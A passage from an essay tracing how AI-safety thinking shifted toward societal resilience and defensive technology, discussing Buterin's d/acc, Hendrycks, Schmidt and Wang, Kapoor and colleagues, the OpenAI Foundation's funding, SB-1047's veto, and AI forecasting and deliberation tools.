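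The arrival of capable AI that anyone can use fits the dates better. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Meta began releasing capable open-weight models in 2023, both between the two proposals. People also cite this wide availability as their reason. According to Zaremba, OpenAI's early team thought that benefiting society depended mainly on solving technical alignment, but the foundation now considers that only part of the problem as AI spreads across sectors and countries. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and say this motivates their work on protection beyond alignment and nonproliferation.

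However, the wide availability of AI models explains a turn toward protection much better than a turn away from central institutions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also saw that open-weight models could help terrorists, and they asked governments to restrict dangerous capabilities. Someone who thinks those restrictions will fail has more reason to secure a hospital's computers, but either a national agency or the hospital could do that work.

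Buterin had been funding defensive projects for two years when he published his essay on d/acc. The crisis on OpenAI's board began only ten days before the essay, too late to inspire d/acc, but it gave him a vivid example of a small group using its power badly and may have made his readers more receptive.

The setbacks to AI regulation also came too late to have started the shift toward defensive technology, though they may have kept it going. California's SB-1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for safety before release, and would have made developers liable if they took too little care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, ten months after Buterin's essay and four months after Clifford announced his program. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025.

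There isn't much direct evidence even for that. Buterin disagreed with critics who called SB-1047 a threat to open source, because its cost thresholds exempted most models. He objected that the bill was too closely tied to how developers built AI at the time. Developers were already moving some spending from training models to running them, which a threshold based on training costs would miss. Clifford had just helped set up a government institute and a summit, so he was hardly reacting to the collapse of public efforts. And the 2021 paper expressed doubt that regulation would be enough before any of these laws failed.

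By 2026 it had become more plausible that slow government action was shifting attention toward defensive technology. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, cites a New York Times report that AI is increasingly leaving governments behind, and describes their response as mostly debating, drafting and waiting. If a city doesn't expect an effective law soon, it has good reason to improve its own defenses.

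Fear of concentrated power best explains the decentralized part of Buterin's proposal, since he repeatedly gives it as his reason. *d/acc* describes the idea as extending the values behind cryptocurrency, such as resistance to censorship, to other areas of technology. AI made the fear more urgent because it could let rulers monitor people they previously lacked the attention to watch. But the same fear leads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to favor a balance between powerful states, so it leads to decentralization only if one also distrusts those states.

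Defenses had also become easier to build. Buterin lists secure hardware, better ways to isolate programs from each other, and formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended). He also says that writing any software had become much easier in the two years before January 2025. Advances in biotechnology had made vaccines and other medical tools more accessible. These changes fit both the timing of the shift in attention and the choice of projects. They would also explain why investors became interested, since Clifford expected some of the work to produce great companies.

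AI companies may have a less admirable motive for supporting defensive technology. If the public comes to see harm from AI as something that schools, hospitals and cities must prepare for, it may ask less of the companies that built the models. This possibility is worth considering for the OpenAI Foundation, which has a stake in OpenAI. But its program also pays for independent institutions to evaluate models, which a funder trying to deflect blame would probably avoid.

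The dates and stated reasons suggest that capable, widely available AI drew attention to protection, and that new technology and money let people act on it. Buterin gave the movement a name and a political philosophy, but most later funders adopted its focus on protection without much of the philosophy.

### Reforming institutions as well

Some proposals fit neither model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, describes a cycle in which a society forecasts and assesses the risks of AI, identifies possible responses, and carries out suitable ones and measures whether they work. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. That definition includes better judgment in the first two steps and better protection in the third, and it doesn't specify whether a government or a crowd should take any of them.

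The cycle is useful for deciding what to improve. Suppose a society has a 90% chance of recognizing a danger in time, a 90% chance of then choosing a good response, and a 30% chance of carrying it out. It succeeds about 24% of the time. Recognizing every danger in time would raise this only to 27%, but doubling its ability to carry out the response would raise it to 49%. Recognition would be the weak step in an outbreak that nobody has noticed, but it clearly wasn't with the PHP flaw, which maintainers had known about for two years.

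These percentages aren't known for real societies, so somebody has to measure what those societies can do. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes to define the kind of resilience that matters, identify the capacities that probably produce it, and design a way to measure them. It also points out that public policy affects how people turn resources into resilience. For example, two cities might own the same number of air filters, but only one might have staff who replace them.

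Kapoor and colleagues come closest to combining the two sides of the debate. In November 2026, they announced a research organization based on the view that AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. They think institutions provide stability and need serious reform. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks and want it to become central.

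Kapoor and colleagues criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them. Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to know how regulators could make testing faster, whereas an enthusiast may ignore the trials and a skeptic may only point out the delay.

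A vaccine designed in a day offers little defense if approval takes a year, and neither a better forecast for the health minister nor open-source instructions would remove that delay by itself. Buterin partly agrees. In 2023 he complained that American regulators had delayed Covid-19 tests and vaccines. But he usually favors technology that needs less permission, while Kapoor and colleagues would change how institutions grant it.

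The claim that resilience is the most neglected defense is hard to check, because it depends on what counts as spending on resilience. Grants labeled "AI resilience" are small, but ordinary spending on hospitals, sewers and computer security also helps a society withstand harm from AI. How the spending is labeled probably matters less than whether anyone is funding the slowest step in building resilience.

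### The return of tools for judgment

Interest in forecasts and advice revived as the tools improved, so protection did not simply replace the effort to improve judgment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to equip "leaders at all levels" with AI forecasts on questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan this decade. They wrote in March 2025 that AI was already about as accurate as the best people at some kinds of forecasting. That was optimistic, since the best bots were still well behind Metaculus's professional forecasters, but it was close to the truth by the summer of 2026.

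AI systems from different organizations may independently reach similar forecasts, which could increase public trust. But models trained on the same news articles could share a mistake, and their agreement would make the mistake more convincing.

They recommend AI forecasts, along with a legal duty for AI agents to be loyal to their users and keep them informed, as a response to people gradually losing control. Yet they also expect that loss of control to come from many sensible decisions to rely on AI, because anyone who refuses its guidance will fall behind. A minister who depends on the forecasts might be better informed and still contribute to the loss of control.

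Interest in tools for the public also revived. *d/acc* gives more weight than the first essay to technology that helps communities make good judgments, not just defend themselves from attackers. One example is pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short statements and software looks for points of agreement and groups of people with similar opinions. Buterin sees it as closely related to Community Notes, but pol.is suits people who want to cooperate, while Community Notes suits people who may not. Clifford, too, asked founders for ways to preserve a shared sense of reality.

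Governments kept experimenting with AI advice. The United Arab Emirates, for example, gave an AI system a seat in its cabinet. In October 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities use AI to improve public services. So a funder of defensive technology was also strengthening public institutions, although improving a bus service or a clinic is different from advising a president in a nuclear crisis.

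The 2021 agenda's two proposed tools may develop at different speeds. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. A forecast about an invasion eventually turns out right or wrong, so developers can use the result to improve the next model, but a suggestion to ask about fuel deliveries is much harder to score.
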